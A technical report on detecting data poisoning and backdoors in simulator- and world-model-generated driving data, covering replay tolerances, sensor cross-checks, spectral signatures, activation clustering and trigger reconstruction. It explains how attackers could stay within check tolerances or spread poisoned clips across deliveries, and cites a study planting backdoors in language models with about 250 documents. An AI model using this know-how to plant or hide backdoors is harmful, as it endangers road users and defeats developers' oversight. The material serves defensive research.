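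| Scene | Whole run, any load | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Vehicle hits pedestrian, second vehicle nearby | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost zero | Almost zero |

*Largest standard deviation in the position of any road user at any moment, as measured by Chance and colleagues.*

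A replay check on CARLA should therefore run on a machine with spare capacity and stop comparing at the first collision.

Small differences in position can change the result of a test. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving system. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number or type of safety violations changed between runs. In one scenario, the car met another at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it crossed safely, got stuck, hit the other car, or got stuck and then hit both the other car and a motorcyclist.

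In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin used a newer version of CARLA and a different set of 220 scenarios. Of these, 96 (43.6%) gave varying results, and 46 of those gave three or more different results in ten runs. A known bug in how this version of CARLA detects collisions may account for some of the variation. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied, but its scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists.

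The same study also compared what the car's sensors recorded and what the car did at each step. Average similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but this figure exaggerates the difference at each step because the researchers multiplied the similarity scores of all the steps together. Twelve seconds contain 240 steps with two scores each, so an average score of 99.5% is enough to bring the product down to about 10%.

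In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three sensor readings, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scene. The researchers expect that fixing the set-up would make runs much more repeatable. Until then, a security team can reduce the problem by making the car follow its recorded path during the replay, so that the driving system can't turn a small difference into a large one.

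Replaying a scene catches incorrect input records and edits made to the clip after the simulator wrote it. It misses a malicious mesh or scenario file because the replay uses the same file. It also misses malicious simulator code unless the team replays the scene in a clean copy of the simulator built from reviewed source code.

### How much difference to allow

Since exact repetition is rare, the team needs a tolerance, the largest difference it will accept without investigating. Chance and colleagues chose one centimetre for positions. A tolerance of a metre could not distinguish a collision from a near miss, while a billionth of a millimetre would flag rounding errors.

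The team should apply the tolerance to each run, since an average can hide rare failures. In an early test by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. If those three had been off by exactly 10 centimetres, the standard deviation would have been 0.55 centimetres, comfortably within tolerance. At that failure rate, a team that tried only 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

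An attacker who knows the tolerance can keep changes within it. A tolerance of one centimetre leaves little room, because slowing a rider from 6 to 4 metres per second puts the rider 20 centimetres out of place within a tenth of a second. A team that accepted CARLA's worst case of 59 centimetres would give an attacker enough room to move a rider from 0.8 to 1.3 metres away from the car's path. Someone who controls the simulation computers could also overload them on purpose, so that the engineers get used to large differences and relax the tolerance.

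A limit on positions doesn't catch changes in appearance. Images need their own tolerance, because graphics cards don't always draw a scene identically. If the team accepts differences of two brightness levels out of 256, an attacker can add a pattern that changes brightness by two levels and still pass the check. Ordinary rendering differences should vary from clip to clip while a planted pattern repeats, but only a test across many files can detect that repetition.

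Replaying a scenario once does little to verify a stored pass-or-fail result. If the scenario passes in three runs out of ten, a stored pass could be honest or the best of several attempts. The validation evidence should therefore include the pass rate over a fixed number of runs. Researchers sometimes drop unstable tests instead, as in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), where 1% to 5% of the tests were unstable. That is reasonable when building a research dataset, but in a release suite it would give a dishonest engineer an excuse for deleting failures.

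### Recomputing the labels

A simulator's labels follow from geometry, so a second program can calculate them again from the stored coordinates. An object of height h at distance Z from the camera is

f × h / Z

pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,250, a rider 1.8 metres tall and 22 metres away should be about 102 pixels tall. The calculation uses little computing power, but someone has to write and maintain the program separately from the simulator, or both may contain the same tampering.

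The program compares its rectangle with the stored one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A score of 0.5, which many researchers accept when they grade object detectors, is too low here because it would let an attacker move the label of a rider 0.7 metres wide by 13 pixels, or 23 centimetres at that distance. Requiring 0.9 limits the shift to about two pixels.

This check finds labels that someone has deleted, moved or renamed. However, developers also leave some objects unlabeled on purpose because they are too small or too well hidden. *DriveOddsBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving world models, uses only road users that are at least 20 pixels tall and have at least five lidar points on them. If someone raised a similar lidar minimum from five points to fifty, many distant riders would lose their labels. A checking program that read the same settings file would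 not flag these deletions, so it needs its own copy of the rule.

Comparing a scene's labels with the request does not catch clean-label poisoning, because those labels are correct by design. It also misses any mismatch between a generated image and the requested layout if the image's label was taken from that layout.

### Comparing the sensors

In a simulator, all the virtual sensors measure the same scene, so their readings should agree. Laser points that fall on the rider in the camera image should lie about 22 metres away. If the car drives at 12 metres per second and the rider approaches at 6, radar should measure a closing speed of 18 metres per second.

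Comparing data from different sensors catches someone who edits only one kind, and images are the easiest kind to edit. Shuai and colleagues pasted their yellow-helmeted rider only into front-camera frames from nuScenes, a public dataset that also contains lidar and radar recordings. Those recordings should show empty road where the pasted rider appears. A developer who trains only on the camera frames could still check them against the lidar.

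The tolerance has to allow for timing, because a spinning lidar may take a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and the gap to the rider closes by 1.8 metres in that time. It also has to allow for dark clothing, which reflects few laser pulses. The check cannot detect tampering with something all the sensors share, such as the scenario file. It can also miss a coloured patch on a mesh if the patch doesn't show up in lidar or radar data.

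### Motion and persistence

A program can also follow each object from frame to frame and look for impossible behaviour, such as a bicycle gaining 10 metres per second in a tenth of a second or two solid objects occupying the same space. These checks catch crude edits, but a careful attacker can make edits that pass them. Shuai and colleagues adjusted their rider's size and position in each frame to match the motion of an approaching cyclist.

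An object's disappearance in the middle of a scene is harder to disguise. *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (Mariani, Maag and Gottschalk, 2026) describes a check for this in simplified traffic videos seen from above. The program links each vehicle to any object of the same type that it overlaps in the next frame, a tenth of a second later. A vehicle with no link to the next frame has disappeared.

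At first, more than half of the real clips failed because vehicles often drive out of view. The researchers then ignored disappearances in the outer 10% of the picture.

| Length of road in view | Real clips, whole picture | Real clips, edges ignored | Generated clips, edges ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 52% | 2% | 33% |
| 20 m | 56.6% | 1% | 45.5% |
| 25 m | 66.7% | 0% | 55% |

*Share of clips, each 12.8 seconds long, in which at least one object disappeared, as measured by Mariani and colleagues.*

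Ignoring the edges almost eliminated false alarms on real traffic and showed how often an ordinary generator loses vehicles. Mariani and colleagues counted disappearances in a third to a half of the clips, although they write that the only problem with object permanence they noticed when watching the videos was some vehicles slowly vanishing at red lights. A team that relied on people watching clips would probably miss many disappearances too.

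In *Action Forcing*, Sundar, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, where objects appear from nowhere, using video generated from the viewpoint of a small delivery-style rover. Their detector found 12 of 15 confirmed cases and raised no false alarms on 22 clean generated clips or 32 real clips. These are the best published rates for this kind of check on street-level video, but the samples are small. Zero false alarms in 32 clips is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

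Playing a clip backwards turns a disappearance into an appearance, so the same detector might find riders who vanish. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a car's camera moves much faster than a rover's.

### A second simulator or an independent detector

A second simulator can check both safety tests and single scenes, once someone has converted the maps and models. The comparison should use the position of each road user rather than driving results, which differ too easily between simulators. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping system drove the same road in three simulators and failed in two.

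The comparison can expose malicious code in the first simulator, but not a false scenario file or map that both of them load.

An independent detector is an object-recognition model that examines the finished frames without access to the simulator's log. The team compares its findings with the labels, which can reveal a green light labelled "red", a rider without a label, or a label on an empty stretch of road. The detector will usually miss a faint pattern, and at night it will miss some real riders.

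The detector must not be trained on the pipeline's own output, or it may share the same backdoor. A second detector may help less than it seems. When Sundar and colleagues replaced their detector with one of a different design, the two gave the same answer on all 37 test clips and missed the same three cases, though their agreement elsewhere may only mean that both were right.

### A rider who vanishes between two frames

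Suppose a night clip has ten frames per second. In frame 40, the oncoming rider is 22 metres away, and in frame 41 the road is empty. At a closing speed of 18 metres per second, the rider should be 20.2 metres away in frame 41 and should not pass the car for another 1.1 seconds.

This could happen in at least three ways. Someone could have painted the rider out of the stored images. A tampered simulator could have left the rider out of every sensor's output while still recording the rider in its log. Or someone could have pasted the rider into real footage, as Shuai and colleagues did.

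| Check | Painted out afterwards | Tampered simulator | Pasted into real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request against log | No | No | No request exists |
| Replay | Yes | Only in a clean copy | No, but the original recording would show the edit |
| Recomputed labels | Only if the label is missing too | No | No stored geometry for the pasted rider |
| Camera against lidar | Yes | No | Yes, if lidar data exists |
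| Persistence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent detector | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Whether each check should flag the clip.*

The persistence check and the detector should flag all three clips, but they would also flag many harmless ones. A rider who passes behind a parked van, for example, is visible in one frame and missing from a later one. At ten frames per second, the van usually covers the rider gradually. A 1.8-metre bicycle passing behind the van's edge at 6 metres per second takes 0.3 seconds to disappear, or about three frames. At two frames per second, the same bicycle can disappear between consecutive frames.

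In a simulator, the program checks whether the van is hiding the rider by drawing a straight line from the camera to the rider's stored position. If the line hits the van, the rider is hidden, and if it hits nothing, the rider should be visible. In real footage, lidar can often make the same check possible, because a laser pulse that returns from a wall behind the rider's expected position shows that no van was in the way.

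Without geometry or lidar, the program has to wait for the rider to come out from behind the van. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, scores whether an object reappears after being hidden separately from whether it stays the same while visible. But the clips of Shuai and colleagues contain only four frames after the rider disappears, so they may end before a rider who really is behind the van would reappear. An attacker could also erase the rider as a van passes, which would leave no sudden disappearance to detect.

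This example and its table are inferred from the published design of the attack. Shuai and colleagues left detecting their clips to future work, and no one else appears to have tested these checks on them.

### Why world models are harder to check

A world model stores no coordinates, so the team cannot look up the rider's position, recompute a label from it, or draw a line to check whether a van is in the way. The team has to estimate positions from the video, which is much less accurate. *DriveOddsBench* measured the gap to the car in front from real video alone, and one measurement in ten was off by more than 6 metres at the four-second mark. If measurements of riders are about as accurate, slowing a rider from 6 metres per second to 4 would take three seconds to change the rider's position by that much.

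World models also break physical rules without an attacker. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) evaluated 1,280 videos from eight generators on tasks in mechanics, optics and other areas, and the best generator scored 57.76 out of 100. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes object permanence, the continued existence of objects while they are hidden, as an open problem for video generators.

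The request can supply some of the missing geometry. *M4World* (2026) uses the 3D box that the user requested for an object to calculate where the object should appear in each camera's image, then crops those areas. It uses a vision-language model to check whether the crops show the same object. A team looking for missing riders would also have to check whether each crop shows a rider.

The method skips any cut-out whose shorter side is 100 pixels or less. With a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a rider 0.7 metres wide exceeds that limit only within about 9 metres of the camera, a distance in which a car travelling at 12 metres per second could barely stop. A lower limit would cover riders farther away, but the model's answers would probably be less reliable.

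Other methods compare images from cameras whose views overlap. *OmniDrive* (2026) matches points in neighbouring images, using the known positions of the cameras, and measures how similar the colours and shapes are. In nuScenes, the front camera and its neighbours each cover 70 degrees and point 55 degrees apart, so each pair shares only 15 degrees. Only the front camera covers the middle 40 degrees of its view, where an oncoming rider usually is, so these methods cannot check that area.

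Even in the shared strips, a threshold based on real video would reject ordinary generated clips. *HelloWorld* (2026) measures how far matched points lie from where the cameras' geometry says they should be. Real video scored 1.73, while generated video scored about 6.5 before extra training and 4.2 after it. A threshold raised to 4.2 to accept generated clips would also accept tampered clips with far more geometric error than real video.

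*WorldLens* (2025) offers a broader automatic reviewer that flags problems such as vehicles passing through buildings. Its published examples are encouraging, but they are individual cases, so a team can't estimate the false-alarm rate from them.

Replaying a clip to check it is also harder, because the same model can produce different video on different hardware. Sundar and colleagues ran one world model with identical weights and seeds on two kinds of graphics hardware. The average brightness of the frames differed by 0.43 in the first half-second of video and by 13.08 in the eighth half-second. The development team therefore has to record which hardware made each clip and keep some of that hardware available for checking.

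*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) proposes generating the next moment several times with different seeds and measuring how much the results disagree. Disagreement predicts ordinary errors well, because the model is uncertain where it had little training data. It might not reveal a backdoor, because a model trained on many examples in which a certain rider disappears could erase the rider with every seed. The low disagreement would then make the clip look trustworthy.

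The more ordinary errors the generator makes, the less useful an alarm is. Suppose 500 of 10,000 clips are poisoned and a persistence check finds 80% of them, the rate Sundar and colleagues measured for appearing objects. If the check wrongly flags 2% of the other clips, its highest rate on real traffic, the team gets 400 correct alarms and 190 false ones. If it flags 33%, its lowest rate on generated traffic, the team gets 3,135 false alarms, and about one alarm in nine is correct.

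The team can discard every flagged training clip without finding out why it failed, but should record what each discarded clip was meant to show. If the filter removes a third of all clips but nearly every clip with a yellow helmet, the remaining data will have too few riders in yellow helmets, and the team should investigate the generator.

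## Looking for planted patterns across a whole dataset

Checking clips one at a time misses some tampering. For example, a faint pattern may appear on riders whose labels are right, whose motion is plausible and whose positions match the request. Only the pattern's repetition across clips is suspicious, so the team has to compare many files with one another.

### Why overall quality scores miss tampering

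Developers usually judge a generator by its FID. Two of the attack studies measured this score with and without tampering.

| Generator | FID, untampered | FID, tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnails, repeating pattern | 9.03 | 9.47 |
| Thumbnails, two finer patterns | 9.03 | 9.01 and 8.99 |
| Larger photographs, trained from scratch | 14.99 | 15.89 and 15.58 |
| Larger photographs, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | 23.07 | 25.23 and 24.84 |
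| Driving clips with a vanishing rider | 29.5 | 23.1 and 22.8 |

*The driving figures come from Shuai and colleagues and the others from Lu and colleagues. Lower is better.*

The repeating pattern changed the thumbnail score by only 0.44, although every training picture of one class carried it. Someone who downloads a generator has no clean version to compare it with, so a score of 9.47 would seem normal to them. Shuai and colleagues don't explain why their poisoned model scored better than the clean one, but the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

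FID is also insensitive to small groups. If an attacker alters a share s of the pictures, and δ² is the average squared distance by which this moves their features, the FID between the dataset before and after tampering is at most

s × δ²

At a poison rate of 0.1%, this limit is a thousandth of what it would be if every picture carried the pattern. Calculating FID separately for each class helps somewhat, since poison confined to one of ten equal classes makes up ten times as large a share of that class as of the whole dataset. But FID needs thousands of pictures to be stable, and rare classes may not have that many.

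Lu and colleagues also report the Inception Score, which rises when an image-recognition network identifies each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes. With the repeating pattern, the score rose from 10.03 to 16.01 on thumbnails, a change most developers would welcome. On larger photographs it barely moved, from 10.01 to 9.87. A team therefore can't rely on the score to reveal a planted pattern.

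FID detects clumsy attacks. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on marked pictures without precautions, FID rose to 79.21, but the attack hardly worked.

Ordinary test scores can be just as misleading. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process program code, reports that poisoning could lead developers to prefer the poisoned model. Every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poison rate of 1%.

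### Spectral signatures

A better approach is to look for a small group of examples that the network treats differently from the rest. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) does this using the features that a classifier learns from the suspect data.

The team trains a classifier on the whole dataset and records each picture's features, the numbers that the network computes shortly before it chooses a label. It then takes one label at a time, such as "cyclist", and averages the features of all the pictures with that label. Next, it finds the direction v in which the features vary most around this average. Each picture gets an outlier score

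τᵢ = ((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)²

where Rᵢ stands for the picture's features and R̄ for the average. The team deletes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new classifier on the rest.

The method works because a backdoor pattern is a good predictor of its label. Training makes the network respond strongly to the pattern, which pushes the poisoned pictures away from the clean ones, even if the pattern is a single pixel. The calculation failed when Tran and colleagues tried it on the raw pixels.

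The tests used CIFAR-10 thumbnails, with 5,000 pictures per class. Each test added 250 or 500 pictures of another class, each with a small mark and the wrong label. In most runs, the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned pictures. In the worst run with the main network, 57 of the 250 survived, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a clean network.

The mathematics shows why rare poison is harder to find. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

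‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the clean and poisoned pictures, σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At 5%, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. At 0.1%, they have to be about 77σ apart. The method can still succeed with less separation, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

The team also has to estimate the number of poisoned pictures, because the method deletes one and a half times that estimate from every class. A team that expects 250 poisoned pictures deletes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If the estimate is right, at least 3,500 of those are clean. In driving data, many of the outliers will be unusual scenes that the developer paid to generate.

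Clean-label poisoning is a more serious problem. The main tests of the method used wrongly labelled pictures, which differ from their neighbours in obvious ways. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied the method to an attack whose poisoned pictures lie close to the clean ones in feature space. The researchers specified which class to search and let the method flag 135 pictures from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. It found none of the poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in its best case.

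### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use similar features but divide them into groups. They train a network on the suspect data, record the last hidden layer's activations for each picture, and separate them by label. They reduce each picture's activations to ten numbers, then use the standard k-means algorithm to split the pictures with each label into two clusters.

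The algorithm always produces two clusters, even when the data is clean, so the team needs a way to tell whether one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Retraining:** Train a new network without the suspect cluster and ask it to label those pictures. If it mostly chooses one other class, the cluster is probably poisoned.
- **Size:** Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, and no more unevenly than 70 to 30. A much smaller cluster is suspicious.
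- **Separation:** Calculate a silhouette score, which is higher when the clusters are compact and far apart. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

Researchers tested clustering on American traffic signs by adding a sticky note to pictures of stop signs and labelling them as speed limit signs. The clusters separated poisoned from clean pictures perfectly when the poisoned ones made up 15% or 33% of the class. At 10% or less, the researchers could not plant the backdoor, so they could not test whether clustering would detect one at those rates.

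Retraining was the most reliable way to identify the poisoned cluster. The silhouette score for the speed limit class was 0.13 with poison and 0.11 without, a difference too small to detect poisoning reliably. For a mixed class of warning signs, the score was 0.09 with and without poison. The researchers also made a mosaic of the pictures in each cluster, so a person could quickly see that a group labeled as speed limits consisted of stop signs with notes on them.

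Later results are less encouraging. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that feature clustering separates poisoned and clean images poorly when the pattern is subtle, as in a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues did find one-pixel patterns in that dataset, so the choice of method matters. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to patterns that fool unpoisoned networks. The silhouette scores of clean and mixed sets overlapped heavily, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores.

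At a poison rate of 0.1%, k-means would probably split a driving dataset by a larger natural difference, such as day and night. A team can reduce this problem by clustering day and night scenes separately, though other differences will remain.

The method also failed on a generator's training data. When Ding and colleagues applied it to their raindrop-removal attack, each cluster contained about half of the poisoned pairs, no better than chance. Two other ways of plotting the features showed no separation either. A poisoned classifier gives a marked stop sign the same label as a real speed limit sign, but it uses different features to do so, and the difference is visible in its last layer. An image-to-image network doesn't output labels, and the altered traffic lights covered only a tiny part of each picture. The features for 800 pairs also needed 40 gigabytes of memory.

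A team that buys generated pictures can avoid that difficulty by training a classifier on them and examining its features. This should suit the traffic sign attack by Aiken and colleagues, in which about 6% of the pictures in one class had a coloured square and, in the most effective version on German signs, showed the wrong sign. It suits the attack by Lu and colleagues much less well, because nearly every generated picture in the chosen class carried the pattern, so the generated data had no clean majority for the poisoned pictures to stand out from. If the team adds real pictures, the clusters may just separate real from generated pictures in every class. Comparing the suspect class with pictures of the same class from an unrelated generator would work better.

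### Searching for repeated details

An attacker who pastes the same object into many pictures leaves near-duplicates. To find them, the team cuts each frame into overlapping crops and computes a short numerical description of each crop. It then searches for crops that are almost identical but come from unrelated scenes. Checking every pair in a million crops would take about 500 billion comparisons, so the software uses an index that retrieves only likely matches.

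This should work well for pasted traffic lights or a logo. It would work less well for the rider in the experiment by Shuai and colleagues, because they varied the rider's size and position and the driving conditions. A simulator also creates many harmless duplicates, because the same parked car may appear in thousands of scenes. The team can remove those matches using its provenance records, which list the 3D models in each clip, leaving only repeated detail that didn't come from a listed model.

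The survey of backdoor defences also mentions a nearest-neighbour method for some clean-label attacks. The method compares each example's label with those of the examples whose features are most similar. An example labelled "cyclist" whose neighbours are mostly labelled "road sign" is worth inspecting.

Averaging many frames is more sensitive than comparing pairs when a faint pattern always occupies the same part of the frame, because the changing content of the pictures gradually cancels out and the pattern does not. If a trusted copy of the simulator can replay each frame, subtracting the replay first reduces the number of frames needed. Suppose ordinary rendering differences vary by about one brightness level and an attacker has added a pattern of two levels to 5% of the frames. In the average, the pattern has a strength of 0.1 levels. The random differences shrink with the square root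 of the number of frames, so after 900 frames they are down to about 0.03 levels, a third of the pattern's strength. Without the replay, the pictures themselves might vary by 60 levels, and the same result would take more than three million frames. Averaging would blur away a pattern attached to a moving rider unless the team first lined up the riders across frames.

### Similarity between generated images

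*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) looks for requests that make a generator produce suspiciously similar pictures. The method makes several slightly different versions of an input, adding a little more noise if the input is random noise, or an unrelated phrase such as "Iron Man" if it is a text prompt. A clean generator should respond with varied pictures, but a triggered one tends to keep returning the attacker's picture.

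Guan and colleagues use an image-recognition model to convert each picture into features, then measure the similarity of every pair. They treat the pictures as points in a graph and the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. They combine the links into one density score and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold, which they set with about 20 clean examples. The method needs no access to the generator's weights.

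On generators without prompts, the method caught 92% to 94% of triggered inputs on average. On Stable Diffusion, it caught about 85%, and a similar share of its alarms were correct. Because the test contained equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, these figures imply that the method wrongly flags roughly 15% of clean inputs. At that rate, almost every alarm would be false if only one request in a thousand were triggered.

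*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tests the generator itself, which requires access to its weights. The software searches for a noise pattern that makes the generator's pictures as similar to one another as possible. Some patterns have this effect even on clean generators, but the result is usually meaningless, such as a black image or pure static, so the search penalises pictures that are far too simple or too random. If at least half of the remaining pictures closely resemble one another, the software classifies the generator as backdoored. The paper reports nearly 100% accuracy on 177 clean and 196 backdoored generators, but none of these took prompts, whereas driving generators take layouts, text or both.

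Both methods depend on malicious pictures looking alike. Guan and colleagues tested an attack that makes Stable Diffusion draw a bicycle when the prompt contains a trigger and the word "motorbike". The bicycles were as varied as ordinary pictures, and their density scores were nearly the same. A score that combined density with a check of whether each picture matched its prompt solved much of the problem, ranking a triggered input above a clean one 94% of the time.

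The attacks most relevant to driving data also produce varied pictures. Lu and colleagues' generator draws many different aeroplanes from an ordinary prompt, all sharing a faint pattern. Aiken and colleagues' generator can put its square on different signs and in different places. A poisoned world model that erases a rider produces different stretches of empty road. Measuring overall similarity is unlikely to reveal any of these attacks. Comparing the picture with the request is more promising for detecting the missing rider, and searching for repeated details is more promising for the square.

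### Does data augmentation remove poison?

Developers often enlarge a dataset through augmentation, which means altering its examples or generating similar ones. Some researchers have suggested that this cleans the data, because a generator reproduces common features and tends to lose rare ones. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Hammi et al., SECRYPT 2026) tested this on 3D shapes and found the opposite.

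They trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of object, with 1,500 examples of each. In some examples of one kind, they deleted half of the points at random but left the labels correct. In one version of the experiment, the classifier was trained on these objects directly. In the other, a generator was trained on them first, and the classifier learned that class from the generator's output.

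| Poison rate | Attack success, original data | Attack success, generated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

*Increase in missed objects as a share of the whole test set, as measured by Lazrag and colleagues.*

These figures understate the damage. Only half of the test set belonged to the attacked class, so a rate of 17.6% means that the classifier missed about 35% more of that class.

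The study is good evidence that generating more data does not automatically remove poison. It is weaker evidence about driving, because the objects were computer-drawn shapes and the attack did crude, general damage without using a trigger. The generator may also have handled incomplete objects poorly and produced worse shapes, without increasing the number of damaged ones.

Other experiments show that the effect depends on the pattern. When Lu and colleagues planted one weak pattern directly in half of a class, the attack success rate was 36.2%, compared with 14.1% when the pattern passed through a generator. Their repeating pattern became slightly more effective through the generator when the whole class carried it. A team therefore can't rely on a generator to filter out planted patterns unless the team knows which pattern to expect, in which case it could search for that pattern directly.

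Random cropping is more promising for image-to-image networks. Ding and colleagues suggest training on small pieces of each picture, because a trigger in one corner and an altered traffic light in another would then rarely appear together. The attacker would have to either poison more pictures or place the two close together, where a reviewer could more easily notice the connection. In preliminary tests, however, Ding and colleagues could still plant hidden behaviour in some models without poisoning many more pictures.

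### How many clips a team has to check

Suppose that 0.1% of a million clips are poisoned and that reviewers notice 30% of the bad clips they see. A randomly chosen clip then has a 0.03% chance of leading to a discovery. To have a 95% chance of at least one discovery, the team has to review

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.001 × 0.3)

clips, or about 10,000. At 30 seconds each, that takes 83 hours. The 30% is only an assumption, and for a faint pattern the true figure could be close to zero, in which case no amount of watching will help. A team can measure it by secretly adding known bad clips to the reviewers' queue.

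Now suppose the team has an automatic detector that finds 90% of poisoned clips and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 poisoned clips and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones, so only about one in twelve flagged clips is poisoned.

The detector is still useful. If reviewers look at all 10,890 flagged clips, they should recognise about 270 poisoned ones, compared with about three in a random sample of the same size. For training data, the team could discard everything the detector flags, which would also remove 1% of the good clips. But 100 poisoned clips would remain, and some attacks work with fewer.

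### A share or a fixed number

These calculations assume that an attacker has to poison a certain share of the data. If a fixed number of examples is enough, large datasets offer much less protection.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how many planted documents it takes to change a language model's behavior. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, but 100 did not work reliably. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

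The study concerned language models and a simple behaviour, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to driving data, but the general finding might. Clean text almost never contains the attacker's phrase, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the phrase. The same could apply to an unusual coloured square on a road sign. It is less likely to apply to a rider in a yellow helmet, because real footage contains such riders and they don't vanish. A larger dataset would include more of them, so the attacker might have to add more poison to outweigh them.

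Existing driving experiments don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned clips or on their share of the dataset. Shuai and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned clips in each pass through the training data from 853 to 1,707, but the total number of clips stayed almost the same, so the share doubled too. One attack that Guan and colleagues examined planted a backdoor in Stable Diffusion with only three to five pictures, but that attacker controlled the training and didn't have to overcome the influence of a large clean dataset. A clearer test would keep the number of poisoned clips constant while increasing the number of clean ones.

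Until someone does this for driving data, it is safer to assume a fixed number when planning. The table shows what that would mean for the same reviewers and detector.

| Poisoned clips | Size of dataset | Clips to review for a 95% chance | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 900 | 9,990 |
| 250 | 1 million | 40,000 | 225 | 10,000 |
| 250 | 10 million | 400,000 | 225 | 100,000 |

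*Rounded figures.*

In the last case, one person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to review enough random clips, and only about one in 445 alarms would be correct.

### Narrowing the search

Poisoned data is seldom spread evenly across a dataset, because a supplier can tamper only with its own clips and many backdoors affect only one class. In Aiken and colleagues' set of German signs, the square appeared in about 0.14% of all pictures but 6.2% of those in the affected class. With the same reviewers, a team would need to check about 6,900 pictures from the whole set for a 95% chance of finding one with the square, but only about 160 from the affected class.

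The team doesn't know which class the attacker chose, and checking 160 pictures from each of the 43 classes again comes to about 6,900. It can check fewer by starting with the likely targets. Stop signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists are sensible places to begin, because an attacker who wants to cause a crash would probably choose one of them.

The team should review a minimum number of clips from every supplier, however small. Suppose a small supplier delivers 2,000 of the million clips, and 100 of those 2,000 are poisoned. A random sample of 10,000 clips would include only about 20 from this supplier, and the team would have about a 26% chance of discovering the poisoning. Reviewing 200 of the supplier's clips would raise that chance to 95%.

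The detector's alarms are also more informative when the team counts them by group. In a clean delivery of 20,000 clips, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate should flag about 200, give or take 14. If the delivery contains 100 poisoned clips, the detector should flag about 289, far outside the normal range. The team would know something was wrong before opening a clip. False alarms vary with content, and a supplier of rainy night scenes may always have more of them. The best comparison is therefore with the same supplier's earlier deliveries of similar scenes.

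The team can do the same for assets, such as 3D models, maps and generator weights, if its records list the assets in each clip. If clips with a certain rider model set off the detector much more often than similar clips with other riders, that rider model is the first thing to check. Some clean assets will also stand out by chance. If the team compares 5,000 of them and investigates any that are more than three standard deviations above normal, it should expect about seven false leads. It can reduce that number by using a stricter limit or by checking whether the same asset stands out again in new clips.

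To help identify the cause, the team can plot the share of flagged clips by day and compare any jump with the dates of simulator updates, new weights and changes in who had write access. The plot should use the date each file last changed, because someone may have altered an old clip.

An insider who knows about these comparisons could spread the poisoned clips across many deliveries. Twenty bad clips in each of fifty deliveries would add about 18 alarms to the usual 200 per delivery, too few to stand out. The storage logs would then be more useful to investigators than the clips, since they might show one account editing files from all fifty suppliers.

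## Testing the generator and the trained model, and acting on an alarm

No check on the data finds every poisoned clip, so a team should also test the generator before making clips with it and the downstream model before putting it in a car. For a downloaded generator, testing the model may be the only option, since publishers often don't release the training data.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Many tests try to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 tool for image classifiers, searches for the smallest patch for each label that makes the classifier assign that label to almost any picture. Making a clean classifier label almost any picture a "stop sign" takes a large patch. A backdoor gives the classifier a shortcut to the label, so a much smaller patch may be enough.

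The search adjusts a patch p and a mask m, which controls how much of each pixel in the picture x the patch replaces. The altered picture is

(1 − m) · x + m · p

and the search minimises the classifier's error on the chosen label plus a penalty for the total size of the mask. An anomaly index then measures how unusual each label's mask is:

|size − median size| / (1.4826 × median deviation)

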